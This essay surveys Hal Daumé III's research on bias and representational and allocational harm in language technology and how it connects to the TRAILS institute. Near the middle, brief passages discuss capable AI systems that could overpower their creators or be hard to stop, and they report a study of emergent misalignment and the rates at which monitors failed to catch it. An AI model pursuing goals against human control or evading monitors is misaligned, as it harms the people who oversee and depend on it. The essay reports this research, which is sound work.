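# Hal Daumé III's research on bias and harm in language technology, and its influence on the TRAILS institute

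## How Hal Daumé III came to study the social effects of language technology

Hal Daumé III is a professor of computer science at the University of Maryland. He works on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that builds systems to analyse, translate or produce human language. Since 2023 he has also directed TRAILS, the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society, where researchers from four universities study what makes AI worth relying on. Two US federal agencies fund the institute. Daumé had been writing about how language technology can harm people for about seven years before he became director, so the institute's ideas may have originated in his research.

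### How a language system learns, and how it can treat groups differently

Translation programs, speech recognisers, spam filters and chatbots are all NLP systems. Engineers used to write many of their rules by hand. Most of these systems now use machine learning, which Daumé called "programming by example" in a University of Arkansas podcast, Moehring's *Human Imperfections in AI with Hal Daumé* (2022). The developer collects many inputs and the output she wants for each, and a learning algorithm produces a program that maps the inputs to the outputs.

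For a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, the examples are ordinary text and the desired output is the next word. Teaching slides from the University of Chicago give the simplest version, which only counts. In their tiny training text the word "UChicago" occurs three times, twice before "is" and once before "for". So the model's estimates are:

P("is" | "UChicago") = 2/3 and P("for" | "UChicago") = 1/3

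Counting fails for longer passages because most long strings of words never occur twice. Modern models use adjustable numbers instead. In an example from a university data science course, DS100's *Intro to LLMs* (2024), a model has to continue "Once upon a". It represents each word by a list of 3,000 numbers, multiplies each list by a table of weights, and averages the results. It then scores each of the 32,000 items in its vocabulary by comparing the average with that item's stored list, and converts the scores into probabilities. Training on a huge amount of text adjusts the numbers so that the word that actually came next gets a higher probability. This procedure cannot distinguish a rule of grammar from a common prejudice, since both are regularities in what people wrote.

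Daumé told Moehring of a big technology company whose résumé filter in effect screened out women, because it had learned from biased hiring. A company might train such a filter on ten years of applications to predict whether each applicant was hired. If its managers mostly hired men, words that appear more often on women's résumés, such as the name of a women's college, will tend to go with rejection. The filter will then give lower scores to résumés with those words, even if the developers deleted every applicant's name and sex beforehand.

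He was wary of blaming the data alone, though. His other example was a carmaker's voice control that worked badly for women. Much of its training speech apparently came from people in computer science labs, who were mostly men because the profession was mostly male. More recordings of women would probably fix the voice control, but the company with the résumé filter may have no fair past decisions to collect.

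Researchers distinguish two kinds of harm. *Allocational harm* occurs when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between social groups. The filter causes this harm if it marks down a woman's college and she gets no interview as a result. *Representational harm* occurs when a system stereotypes or demeans a social group, or fails to recognise that it exists. If the company replaced its filter with a tool that summarised each résumé for a recruiter, and the tool called men "decisive" and women "supportive" on identical records, it would be stereotyping women even if the recruiter invited everybody to interview.

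The recruiter will probably not invite everybody, and the adjectives may affect who gets an interview, so one kind of harm can lead to the other. They still need different fixes, because a company could equalise its interview rates without changing the summaries. Daumé also told Moehring about an image tool that labelled a photograph of Black people as gorillas. This was plainly a harm, although nobody lost a job or was refused a loan because of it. The developers stopped the tool from ever producing the word "gorilla", which prevented a repeat of the insult but did not fix the underlying cause, and the tool could no longer label photographs of actual gorillas.

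### From algorithms to the people who use them

Daumé's *Curriculum Vitae* (2023) lists a mathematics degree from Carnegie Mellon, a doctorate from the University of Southern California in 2006, four years at the University of Utah, and a post at Maryland from July 2010. His thesis, written before he turned to the social effects of language technology, was on structured learning, which deals with outputs made of many linked decisions. For instance, to label every word in a sentence as a noun, verb and so on, a system has to choose labels that make sense together. In 2009, he published a method with John Langford and Daniel Marcu that treats such a problem as a search, in which each choice depends on the ones before it.

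Another early interest was domain adaptation, the problem of making a system that learned from one kind of text, such as newspapers, work on another, such as medical notes. *Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*, his 2007 paper, was nominated for a test-of-time award ten years later. Researchers in that field treat the mismatch as a matter of accuracy. In hindsight, the technical problem is close to a social one, because if a speech recogniser learns from one group's speech and a different group has to use it, the same mismatch determines whom the product works for.

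The first signs that Daumé had turned to the social effects of language technology appeared on his research blog in 2016. In June, in *Language bias and black sheep* (2016), he warned that links between racial descriptions and racial slurs could grow stronger, depending on where a system's text came from. In November he gave a twelve-minute talk on bias in AI and wrote it up as *Bias in ML, and Teaching AI* (2016), saying he was "not an expert" and had learned most of it from other people's papers. A month later, in *Should the NLP and ML Communities have a Code of Ethics?* (2016), he asked why none of the main professional bodies he belonged to had a code of ethics. A conference paper on ethics in NLP by Dirk Hovy and Shannon Spruit had prompted that discussion.

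These posts predate his arrival at Microsoft Research in New York in June 2017, so his interest in the subject did not begin there. An old profile from the Maryland Language Science Center, *Hal Daume III*, lists him in both the machine learning and fairness groups at Microsoft. The fairness group, Microsoft Research's *FATE* (for fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics), draws on sociology, law, anthropology and media studies as well as computing. He does seem to have found collaborators at Microsoft. His colleague Hanna Wallach co-wrote his 2018 paper on documenting datasets, a 2019 interview study of people who build machine learning products, and the 2020 survey "Language (Technology) is Power", which asked researchers on "bias" to say whom a system harms, how and why.

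Part of Daumé's job at Microsoft was advising product teams through Aether, a company-wide body on AI ethics. He told Moehring about a Stanford study which found that speech recognisers from about five large companies, including Microsoft, transcribed African Americans' speech less accurately than white Americans'. By his account, Microsoft went beyond fixing that gap and began a wider effort to cover the ways people speak English, and then other languages. This required linguists who knew the local varieties, and Daumé advised teams on questions like where to find them. Because this is a favourable account of his own employer, it is better evidence of what he worked on than of how well the effort went.

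He has explained the change in his interests at least three times, consistently. In 2022 he told Moehring that engineers could now build powerful technologies that might have unintended consequences or reinforce existing social problems. In *Hal Daumé III is a Language Person*, a Roadmap interview that TRAILS reprinted, he said that he had long worked out of curiosity, until technologies he "had been building for fun" began to affect the world, some time in the previous five to ten years. In *Hal Daumé, Amy Cyphert and Pamela Isom*, an episode of the podcast AI or Not recorded in February 2025, he said that he had been very strongly a technical AI person when he was younger, and that his interests shifted as AI moved out of the universities and into daily life. People's retrospective accounts of their careers can be too tidy, but the 2016 posts fall within the period he gave in the Roadmap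 interview.

Daumé illustrated the argument with a joke from his student days, which he repeated to Moehring, that in machine learning God gives you a matrix (a table of numbers) and your job is to do something with it. The joke describes a field that starts work after someone else has removed the details of who produced the data, under what conditions, and for what purpose. Daumé granted that this abstraction had advanced research a long way, but he complained that bad things happen when researchers use only the abstraction and then release the product into the world. For a 2021 course on machine learning and ethics, he assigned political philosophy for about half the reading, and he found critical studies of actual technologies more useful than trolley problems.

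He continued his technical work. The same *Curriculum Vitae* lists papers on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, alongside the fairness papers of 2019 and after. In his interview with AI or Not, he still called himself essentially an engineer. He also said that TRAILS was, from his perspective, "sort of reflective of" his turn toward human and social questions. This is the closest he comes in these interviews to connecting his intellectual history with the institute, and it describes what TRAILS means to him, not who designed it. He added that he was no sociologist, lawyer or governance expert and that TRAILS let him work with people who were, which suggests that he has also taken ideas from the institute.

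### Helping people in place of replacing them

Daumé said in the Roadmap interview that he wishes people would stop worrying about autonomous AI and build systems that help people, an approach usually called augmentation, as opposed to automation. He traces the field's preference for automation to the 1950s, when its founders wanted machines that could do intelligent-sounding things by themselves, such as play chess.

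Daumé told AI or Not that a developer can replace a worker by recording what the worker does and training a system to reproduce it, but that helping the worker requires finding out how the job is organised, which parts people dislike and which tools they already use. Logs of finished output don't contain that information. He gave the example of truck drivers, who also repair their trucks, so a self-driving vehicle does only part of their job. His argument is also about whose interests count. He said that a 20 percent gain in employee efficiency is good news for the company's owner, and that he was in academia because that was not his goal. Someone who sets out to help has to ask from the start what people want and whether the system makes their lives better or worse.

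The line between augmenting people and replacing them is blurry, and Daumé concedes that much of the underlying technology is the same. A tool that lets one translator do the work of two has helped the first and may well have replaced the second. Augmentation is a sensible aim for a designer, but it doesn't guarantee that the user stays in charge, because assistance can change a person's work in ways she doesn't notice. Daumé's *publications (by date)* include a 2026 experiment, with Connor Baumler as first author, in which 81 people edited AI drafts for writing tasks where their personal style mattered to them. Their edits moved the text toward their own style, but the result stayed closer to the AI's style than to what they wrote unaided, and participants often thought it sounded like them anyway.

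### Present harms and existential risk

The second view is more contentious. In the same Roadmap interview Daumé said "I definitely don't subscribe to the existential risk camp", meaning those who fear that AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The interview is undated, but the interviewer calls the November 2023 upheaval at OpenAI recent and refers to that year's strikes as "this remarkable past summer", so it dates from late 2023 or early 2024. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* recounts that an open letter in March 2023 asked laboratories to pause giant experiments, and that two months later hundreds of prominent people signed a statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

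Daumé said that AI systems were already harming people and that this called for research, better practice and probably regulation. He saw "zero evidence" that a rogue AI was near. "We can barely get a robot arm to pick up a plate," he said. His concerns went beyond bias to deepfakes, misinformation and hacking, because he worried about "a bad guy with an AI, not bad AI". He had already named election interference and hacking as concerns in June 2023, in the University of Maryland's *Hal Daumé III Navigates the Risks and Ethical Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*.

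The best reply builds on his own point that today's systems are underconstrained, and it doesn't depend on robots or malice. He gave the example of someone who asks an image generator for a wintry scene with a fireplace. They don't specify that nobody in it should be naked, but they expect the tool to leave nudity out. If a far more capable system is given a more important task, and its instructions leave out things that people care about, it may damage those things simply by being good at the task, and it may be hard to stop. Fortune (2026) reported that the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned in New Delhi that companies were building systems that could eventually overpower their creators, with civilisation as "collateral damage". Imagining the Digital Future's January 2026 essay, *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, argues that humanity could also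 lose its power gradually. On this view, if people wait for evidence of a rogue system, their precautions will come too late.

That makes the worry coherent, but it doesn't establish how likely the outcome is. The January essay's estimate that it could be more likely than not is a personal judgement. Daumé's irritation at the tone of the debate also had some basis. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and takes the danger seriously, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, using language that resembled science fiction, though others had thought soberly about the risks for years. In the same essay, which Futurism's *In Excelsis AI* quotes, Amodei judges that the world is "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023".

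The part of Daumé's argument that relied on the weakness of the machines has aged worst. AI systems now carry out long software tasks with little supervision, which the chatbots of early 2024 could not. Even robot arms have improved, partly through his own work. For *TraceVLA* (2025), Ruijie Zheng and colleagues, including Daumé, trained a model on 150,000 recorded robot movements. On four tasks with a physical arm, it did 3.5 times as well as an earlier model. Those tasks are still far from what a killer robot would have to do, but the plate example no longer supports his argument well.

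His case for attending to present harms doesn't depend on any of that. In another 2026 study, Vaishnav Kameswaran, Daumé and colleagues talked to 19 people with disabilities about recorded job interviews that AI assesses. Participants described discrimination by systems that treated other people's bodies and manner as the norm, gave them little information about how the assessment worked, and intruded on their privacy. A study of 19 people can't show how common these harms are, but they would need attention whatever one believes about extinction.

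It is unclear from the titles of Daumé's recent talks whether he still holds his view of existential risk. According to his list of talks, *speaking*, he briefed government agencies and others on the "real risks" of generative AI from December 2023 to December 2025. In March 2026 he spoke on model alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. In May he joined a panel in Baltimore after a screening of *The AI Doc*, a documentary that follows a father-to-be through the perils and promises of AI, according to Dartmouth's *AI's Future Depends on Today's Choices* (2026).

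Daumé's recent research extends beyond the "bad guy" to failures that a developer can cause without intending any harm. In 2026, Huy Nghiem, Daumé and colleagues released a preprint on emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow task makes a language model behave dangerously on unrelated ones. They tracked changes in the models' internal activity across 468 saved stages of training. Their monitors missed 1.8 percent of the dangerous cases and raised false alarms on 2.0 percent of the others.

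## What "bias" means: the 2020 survey of 146 papers

By 2020 NLP researchers had written well over a hundred papers on "bias" in language systems, but they meant very different things by the word. By "racial bias", for example, some meant that a system's numerical representations of African American names were closer to unpleasant words than those of European American names were. Others meant that a program for rating the emotion in a sentence changed its score when the name in the sentence changed. Still others meant that a program for flagging offensive posts gave higher scores to tweets in African-American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English spoken mainly by Black people in the United States. The first two problems concern text about Black people and the third concerns text written by Black people, so a fix for one might not help with the others.

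*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers to find out what researchers thought was wrong with language technology and whether their methods addressed it. Su Lin Blodgett, the first author, was a doctoral student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. According to AIhub's *The Good Robot Podcast* (2023), she interned at Microsoft Research in New York in the summer of 2019, working with Solon Barocas, Daumé and Hanna Wallach. The survey probably grew out of that internship. It would be wrong to treat it as mainly Daumé's, because the first author of a computer science paper usually did most of the work, and Blodgett had been publishing on African American English since 2016.

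### How they sorted the papers

The four searched the ACL Anthology, the main online archive of NLP research, for papers with the keywords "bias" or "fairness" that were available before May 2020. They discarded papers that used these words in senses unrelated to social groups, such as "inductive bias" (the assumptions a learning algorithm starts from). They also dropped papers that used NLP to measure prejudice in society, because those weren't about faults in the systems. Then they followed citations in both directions from the papers they had kept. They also looked through conferences in neighbouring fields but found nothing new. The survey covers only written text, not speech. More than a third of the papers dealt with embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model.

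For each paper they recorded the motivation, meaning the problem that was supposed to justify the work, and the technique, meaning what the researchers actually measured or tried to fix. They sorted both into the same six categories:

| Category | Papers with this motivation | Papers with this technique |
|---|---|---|
| Allocational harm | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harm | 52 | 43 |
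| Questionable correlations | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |
| Surveys and frameworks | 20 | 20 |

The columns add up to more than 146 because many papers had several motivations or techniques. "Questionable correlations" means that a system's behaviour varied with features of language typical of some social group.

The first row is the most damaging. Thirty papers cited harms such as unfair hiring and lending as a motivation, but only four of the surveyed papers offered a way to measure or reduce them. A 2018 paper on gender in embeddings, for example, warned that a résumé filter built on them might discriminate against women, and then measured stereotyping in the embeddings. It did not establish whether the stereotypes would persist after the filter was trained, or whether they would keep anyone from getting an interview. According to the lists in the appendix, two of the four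 papers with an allocational technique had only a vague motivation, so just two of the 30 papers motivated by allocational harms went on to study them. In the slides for their conference talk, Blodgett and colleagues concluded that the field still knew little about which allocational harms language systems cause. One likely reason is that anyone can download embeddings, but few employers will share their hiring records.

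The 23 papers in the "vague" row claimed, for example, that embeddings were "scaling up social injustice", without saying what the injustice was or how embeddings contributed to it. Blodgett and colleagues also reported that 32 percent of the papers showed no apparent normative concern. A normative concern is a reason for calling a system's behaviour good or bad, as opposed to a measurement of that behaviour. One paper on machine translation noted that translations were better for sentences about men, and treated this as a problem of translation quality.

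The 32 percent figure may overstate the share of papers with no normative concern. It matches the 47 papers in the "questionable correlations" row, and if it comes from that row, it is too high, because the appendix also lists about two-thirds of those papers under stereotyping or another harm. One of these is a 2019 study of offensive-language detectors by Maarten Sap and colleagues, which the survey's case study credits with explaining how such detectors could hurt AAE speakers.

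Blodgett and colleagues did not report checking whether two people would sort the same paper in the same way. Reviewers often have two readers work separately and publish how often they agreed. This would have been useful here because some decisions were close: they moved one paper on chatbots out of the "vague" category because of a single sentence. They published their rules and the full lists, so a sceptic can redo the sorting. Even considerable disagreement between readers would not close the gap between 30 and 4, but it might change the 32 percent figure.

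### Three recommendations

Their first recommendation was that NLP researchers draw on what sociolinguists, anthropologists and others know about language and social hierarchy. People hold beliefs about which ways of speaking are correct or educated, and these easily turn into beliefs about the speakers. NLP researchers can adopt these beliefs without noticing. For example, they often call the spelling and grammar of social media "noisy text" and try to "normalise" it, as though good language were whatever existing software handles easily. Blodgett and colleagues also wanted researchers to treat a demeaning portrayal as a harm in itself, whether or not it later leads to someone losing a job.

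The second recommendation was to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why, and to give the values behind that judgement "no matter how obvious such values appear to be". Even researchers who agree that racism is bad can disagree about what a system is doing wrong, and they will not find out if they all just write "racial bias".

The third recommendation was to start from the experience of the communities a system affects, including people who don't use it. Blodgett and colleagues suggested methods such as participatory design, in which developers design technology together with those communities, and asked researchers to question the power that technologists hold over them. Most fairness techniques are designed on the assumption that the system should exist, and they leave the decisions with the developer. The survey cites a 2018 study in which transgender people described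 their experience of software that infers gender from data. More varied training examples might make such software more accurate, but some people would rather it didn't infer their gender at all.

### What "racial bias" leaves out

Blodgett and colleagues used AAE to show what their advice would change. Suppose a researcher reports that a toxicity detector, a program that scores posts for offensiveness, has "racial bias" because it gives higher scores to tweets with features of AAE than to tweets without them. This measurement alone doesn't explain what is wrong.

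The harm depends on what the scores lead to. If a platform removes high-scoring posts, it will remove more posts in AAE, and people who use AAE will have less room to write that way. Some will change how they write to avoid removal, a burden other users don't bear. The scores may also reinforce the idea that AAE is offensive, which could harm even people who have never posted a tweet.

The people harmed are speakers of African American English (AAE), most of them Black Americans, who already face racism elsewhere. Schools have marked AAE speakers down for how they talk, landlords have turned them away, and courts have misunderstood or disbelieved their testimony, although linguists showed long ago that AAE has a consistent grammar. This history is why the behaviour is unjust and not merely inaccurate.

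The full statement would be roughly as follows. The detector rates AAE as more offensive than other English. A platform that relies on it will silence AAE speakers more often or push them to write differently, and it will strengthen the belief that their English is bad. This wrongs them because it repeats a long-standing injustice against Black Americans.

A developer who has only the label might adjust the detector until both kinds of tweet have the same average score. A larger share of AAE posts could still score above the cut-off for removal. With the full statement, she would know to count removals and to ask whether people had started censoring themselves. She would also know to reject fixes such as a tool that rewrites AAE posts in mainstream English, which would lower their scores but put the burden of changing on the people the detector had wronged.

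"Language (Technology) is Power" criticizes six earlier papers on how NLP tools handle African American English (AAE), two of them with Blodgett as first author, for not engaging with the scholarship on AAE or on racial hierarchy. It also retells a story from Ruha Benjamin's book *Race After Technology*, in which an Apple employee working on Siri asked his boss about AAE and was told that Apple products were for "the premium market". The anecdote is second-hand, but if it is accurate, Apple excluded AAE speakers before anyone had collected a dataset that an auditor could examine.

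### Can researchers follow the advice?

Measurement doesn't have to wait for people to agree on what counts as offensive or fair, which they may never do. A researcher who finds that a speech tagger fails on AAE has learned something useful even if she hasn't settled her theory of justice, and the survey calls such findings "critical". Its second recommendation is that researchers state their values, which they can do without persuading everyone to share them. In Radical AI's *Defining Bias with Su Lin Blodgett*, Blodgett said that the field didn't need a single definition or a consensus, only more precise words for each problem. She gave the example of whether a forum should keep posts that say "all lives matter". The forum has to choose even though no choice would satisfy everyone, so it matters who takes part in the decision.

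The third recommendation is harder to follow when a system has many users. A researcher who studies a hospital's translation app can talk to its patients, but a general-purpose language model may have users in most of the world's countries. Some consultation is still possible at that scale. *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (Bhandari, 2025) describes SEA-HELM, a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages. Its developers relied heavily on native speakers and named the region's 700 million speakers as stakeholders.

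Still, a speaker who helps to write test questions gets no say over which systems a company releases. Blodgett told Radical AI that inclusion can look like change while leaving power where it was. For example, a system might learn AAE and let other people use it without penalty while AAE speakers gain nothing. University researchers can do little about this because they don't own the systems. They can ask a community whether it wants a product and publish the answer, but only the company, its customers or a regulator can act on it. It is also easier to ask whether to build a résumé filter than whether to build a language model with thousands of uses. For research on large models, then, the recommendation works better as a demand on companies than as a research method.

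### Bias statements and audits

The survey was taken up most quickly at the 2020 Workshop on Gender Bias in NLP, which asked every author for a statement of what harm the paper was about and who suffered it (Hardmeier, Costa-jussà and colleagues, 2021, *How to Write a Bias Statement*). The organisers credited the survey for the idea, and gave each paper a reviewer from the humanities or social sciences to comment on the statement. Blodgett co-wrote the guide, so the uptake was partly her own doing. One of the guide's sample statements accidentally swaps mainstream English and AAE, so that the faulty detector penalises mainstream English. A statement that said only "racial bias" could not have revealed such a slip, but this one is easy to catch because the rest of the sentence explains the harm to AAE speakers.

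*Situated Data, Situated Systems* (2020) has a section headed "Bias Statement" that gives the authors' nationalities and genders, defines biased language and cites the survey on harm. It says only that who suffers varies with the context and the source of the language. That is reasonable for a paper about a general method, but it also shows how an author could satisfy the rule without committing to much.

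*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined four benchmarks, or standard sets of test items, meant to measure stereotyping. Daumé was not an author, though Wallach was. Each benchmark contrasts a stereotyped sentence with another one and records how a system treats the two. The title refers to an item supposedly about race. It opens with a remark about liking "Norweigan salmon", then tests whether the model prefers an exchange student who stars in art shows and plays or one who stars on the football team. It is hard to say what racial stereotype either choice would reveal.

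The researchers labelled samples of about 100 items and found that the share without any such flaw ranged from 58 percent in the best set to zero in the worst. Ignoring basic errors such as misspellings raised the worst set's share only to 9 percent. They stressed that they were checking whether each benchmark had any clear definition of stereotyping, not whether it followed one approved definition. In *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues (2023), again including Blodgett, examined 90 tests that probe language models with prompts. The aims of these tests were often unstated or ambiguous, or did not match what the tests measured.

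Other researchers followed the first recommendation by drawing on history and social science. In *On the Origins of Bias in NLP*, Elsafoury and Abercrombie (2023) traced the faults of language systems back through five centuries of racism, sexism and homophobia. They argued that the only way to fix biased NLP is to address the social problems that caused it and bring social scientists into the work. This goes too far as advice to a developer, because a platform can stop deleting AAE posts long before public prejudice against AAE ends.

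### Research on large language models

Researchers have cited the survey far more often than they have followed its call to define "bias." In *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, Ghosh and Wilson (2025) counted more than 1,400 citations in under five years. They reviewed 189 papers on bias from the past decade and found that 155 (82 percent) gave no definition of the word beyond examples or a formula. Only three papers both defined bias and cited the survey's call to do so. Most of the reviewed papers that cited the survey did so for other reasons, chiefly its definitions of allocational and representational harm.

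The 82 percent figure does not show what happened after 2020, because the sample includes older papers. Ghosh and Wilson's standard also differs from the survey's. They don't count a formula as a definition because, although it can state clearly what a researcher measured, it doesn't explain why the result is bad. For example, a program that gives older people priority for flu shots treats age groups unequally, and a formula might register that as bias. But older people are at greater risk, and most of us would want the program to give them priority.

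Bhandari looked at 20 papers from 2025 on cultural bias. Three-quarters defined bias concretely, but only 45 percent gave clear normative reasoning, and 60 percent identified the people directly affected only vaguely or not at all. These percentages are rough, because this was a one-person course project and Bhandari picked papers until there were enough. The better papers in the set are the kind of work the 2020 survey recommended. One compared how language models scored interview transcripts from 100 British and 100 Indian job seekers. The Indian candidates got lower scores because of their style of English, and changing the names alone made no difference. This is much closer to measuring an allocational harm than a test on embeddings is, though the scores didn't affect whether anyone was hired.

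Loose definitions are also found outside research on bias. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, found that only about half of the papers discussed whether their test measured what it was supposed to, and that nearly all had at least one weakness.

The clearest recent evidence of the problems this causes comes from Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*. They applied ten tools for detecting gender bias about occupations to the same ten models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. Eight tools found bias, but the other two, both well known, found almost none because the models now tend to answer "unknown" or "equal" when asked directly about a stereotype.

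The researchers then used the eight tools to rank the models from most to least biased. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). W was 0.07, compared with an average of 0.12 for randomly shuffled rankings, so the tools agreed no better than chance.

Guey and colleagues added six weaker models to check whether the tools disagreed only because the original models were too alike to rank. For several tools, the rankings from one half of the questions became more similar to those from the other half, but the tools still didn't agree with each other. Agreement was at chance level even among the six weak models alone. This suggests that the tools measure different things under one name, which is what the 2020 survey found in papers. The result isn't conclusive, because the tests had only 12 to 40 questions each and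 could have missed a weak agreement.

The tools gave conflicting results about who was at a disadvantage. When the models had to choose between equally good candidates, they mostly favoured women, and in a version about social class they picked the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 decisions. When they wrote freely, they repeated the usual stereotypes. Someone has to decide whether a preference for women in a hiring test is a harm or a welcome correction, because the score doesn't measure that. New York City already requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, and an employer who picks the better of two models on one audit could find that it does worse than the other on a different audit.

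## Who is harmed: studies of users, speakers and developers

Between 2018 and 2025, Daumé co-wrote at least five studies that bear on whom a system harms, none as first author. Two came out before the 2020 survey, so they couldn't have followed its advice. Participants had very different roles in the studies. Some labelled text for ten or forty cents an item, while others spent an hour telling an interviewer what it is like to use a product that doesn't understand them.

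### Pronouns

Coreference resolution is the task of working out which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. In "Ana told Ruth that she had won", a program has to determine whether "she" is Ana or Ruth. In "Ana told Robert that she had won", most readers pick Ana because they assume Ana is a woman and Robert is a man. This usually works but fails if Robert goes by "she". Some non-binary people use neopronouns such as "xe" or "ze", and a program that hasn't learned these may not link them to anyone.

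*Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (Cao and Daumé, 2019) describes people whom coreference errors could harm. A search engine might miss pages about someone whose pronouns it can't resolve. A program that extracts work histories from résumés might drop the jobs a man held before he transitioned and changed his pronouns.

They then looked for the places where an assumption of two fixed genders enters, starting with published research. They read about 150 NLP papers that mention gender. Of the 18 coreference papers that dealt with people's gender, as opposed to grammar alone, 17 assumed there are only two genders. They also criticised two of Daumé's own earlier papers.

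Next they tested the people who label training data. Crowdworkers read Wikipedia passages containing a pronoun and two names, and chose the name that the pronoun referred to. The researchers hid different gender clues by changing "he" and "she" to neutral pronouns, cutting first names to initials, turning "sister" into "sibling", and deleting titles such as "Mrs." Accuracy dropped significantly without the gendered pronouns, and names helped too. The other clues made no significant difference, though only 3 percent of the passages contained a title.

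Cao and Daumé concluded that the workers relied most on gender, and especially on social stereotypes. The claim about stereotypes is probably too strong. In one of their examples, Liang sees "herself" in a mirror and the text later mentions "he". A reader can rule out Liang by comparing the two pronouns, without any stereotype about who looks in mirrors, and changing every pronoun to "they" also removes that clue. The reader still assumes that a person keeps the same pronoun throughout, which isn't true of everyone.

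Finally, they built a test set of 95 documents: Wikipedia articles about non-binary people, pieces from LGBTQ periodicals, and fan fiction used with its authors' permission. The best of five existing systems scored 34 out of 100, on a measure that penalises both missed and false links. One of the five had scored 60 on a standard test set. All five detected at least 95 percent of the "he" and "she" pronouns but, on average, only about 13 percent of the neopronouns, and two systems detected none.

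Those systems date from 2010 to 2017, so their scores are a poor guide to today's chatbots. The study covered only English, and its two authors labelled the test set themselves. They wrote that future projects may need to hire "experiential experts", meaning people who know the subject from their own lives. They also didn't measure whether anyone missed out on a job because a system misread their résumé, a gap between motivation and method that the survey also found elsewhere. Blodgett and colleagues, including Daumé, nevertheless cited the paper as one of the few that examined more than a system's predictions and data.

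### Product teams

In *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) studied the people who build machine learning products. Kenneth Holstein began the work as a summer intern at Microsoft Research, and Daumé, Miroslav Dudík and Hanna Wallach were the other co-authors. They interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at 10 companies, then surveyed 267 people anonymously. In the longer interviews, they asked each person to recall a fairness problem and imagine having an oracle that could answer any question about it, which let people describe what they needed without first considering whether such a tool existed.

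Researchers on fair machine learning mostly treated the training data as fixed and adjusted the algorithm, while the product teams usually tried to improve the data first. Among respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem, 73 percent had collected more data, though that is only about 40 people. More data can be hard to get. An engineer working on automated essay scoring said the system needed high-scoring essays by African American students, which were rare in what the team collected. The team didn't know how to find more without paying people to score everything.

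Most auditing methods also required each user's race or gender, which many companies don't have and some may not collect. One hiring team built a tool to guess sex and ethnicity from names and internet addresses, but decided not to use it because it was unreliable. Other teams found that published fairness measures dealt mainly with how opportunities are allocated, while their own problems in web search or image captions were often representational. The 2020 survey found roughly the reverse imbalance in NLP.

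Many teams couldn't say in advance whom they might harm. A program that grades writing, for example, might harm people who learned English as a second language, which a standard check by race and gender would miss. One engineer described the usual way of finding out: "You'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online." Relying on public complaints works best for groups who have an audience and still use the product.

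Better tools would solve only part of the problem. Just 21 percent of respondents said their team gave fairness a lot of priority or more, and 36 percent said it gave none at all. These figures may overstate how much priority the industry gives fairness, because the researchers recruited through personal contacts and, for the interviews, sought out teams whose products had already had bad press. They also spoke only to developers, so the study describes harm only as people inside companies see it.

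The interviews predate ChatGPT, but the complaint about unsuitable measures has persisted. *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024) addresses this problem for systems built on large language models. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) argues that general-purpose benchmarks often miss real disparities and that a valid measure must fit the context of use.

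### AI-generated text and disagreement about harm

*FairPrism* (Fleisig, Amstutz and colleagues, 2023) is a dataset of 5,000 examples of AI-generated text with detailed labels for harms related to gender and sexuality. Eve Fleisig was at Berkeley, and her eight co-authors included Blodgett, Daumé and Wallach. Each example pairs something a person wrote with a system's reply or continuation, because whether a reply is harmful can depend on what it responds to. When someone writes "You're too pretty to be gay" and the system answers "Thank you!", the answer is polite but accepts the stereotype.

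Annotators rated stereotyping and demeaning content separately, in both the person's text and the system's. A stereotype applies an overgeneralised view of a group and may be flattering, while demeaning content insults or disrespects the group. Fleisig and colleagues ran three hate-speech detectors on the data and found nearly identical overall scores. On examples that were stereotyping but not demeaning, however, one detector was right 64 percent of the time and the other two only 25 and 22 percent, a difference that a company choosing by overall score would miss.

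Three people labelled each example, and the dataset keeps all three judgements. Most older datasets kept only the majority's answer, which makes a two-to-one split look the same as a unanimous vote. If the dissenter is the only annotator the remark insults, a majority vote discards the judgement that probably matters most. Separate ratings also let a developer train a detector to recognise contested text and send it to a human reviewer.

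The 206 annotators came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The researchers chose them to resemble the US population in most respects, although 36 percent identified as LGBTQ+ and 43 percent said they had faced discrimination because of their gender. To protect the annotators' privacy, the researchers deleted the link between each person's answers and their demographic details. A user of the dataset can therefore see that annotators disagreed about a joke but can't check whether gay annotators objected to it and straight ones didn't. The researchers also excluded workers who didn't say that gender is different from sex assigned at birth. They did this because they needed people who could recognise transphobic text, but it removed one of the disagreements that exist among the public.

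FairPrism can't show how often chatbots harm people in ordinary use, because its human messages came from hate-speech datasets and some prompts told the model to be "prejudiced, bigoted, and opinionated". The systems, such as GPT-3, are also long out of date. The 2026 comparison of ten gender-bias tools is a better guide to current behaviour.

*Position* (2026) argues that fairness failures in generative models are a problem of evaluation. Its sample report card also checks whether a model refuses the same request more often for one group, a harm that FairPrism's labels don't directly cover. The card explicitly excludes allocational harms. It is deliberately minimal and covers only women and men who are Muslim or Christian, so it would miss the people Cao and Daumé wrote about.

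### What speakers of African-American English told researchers

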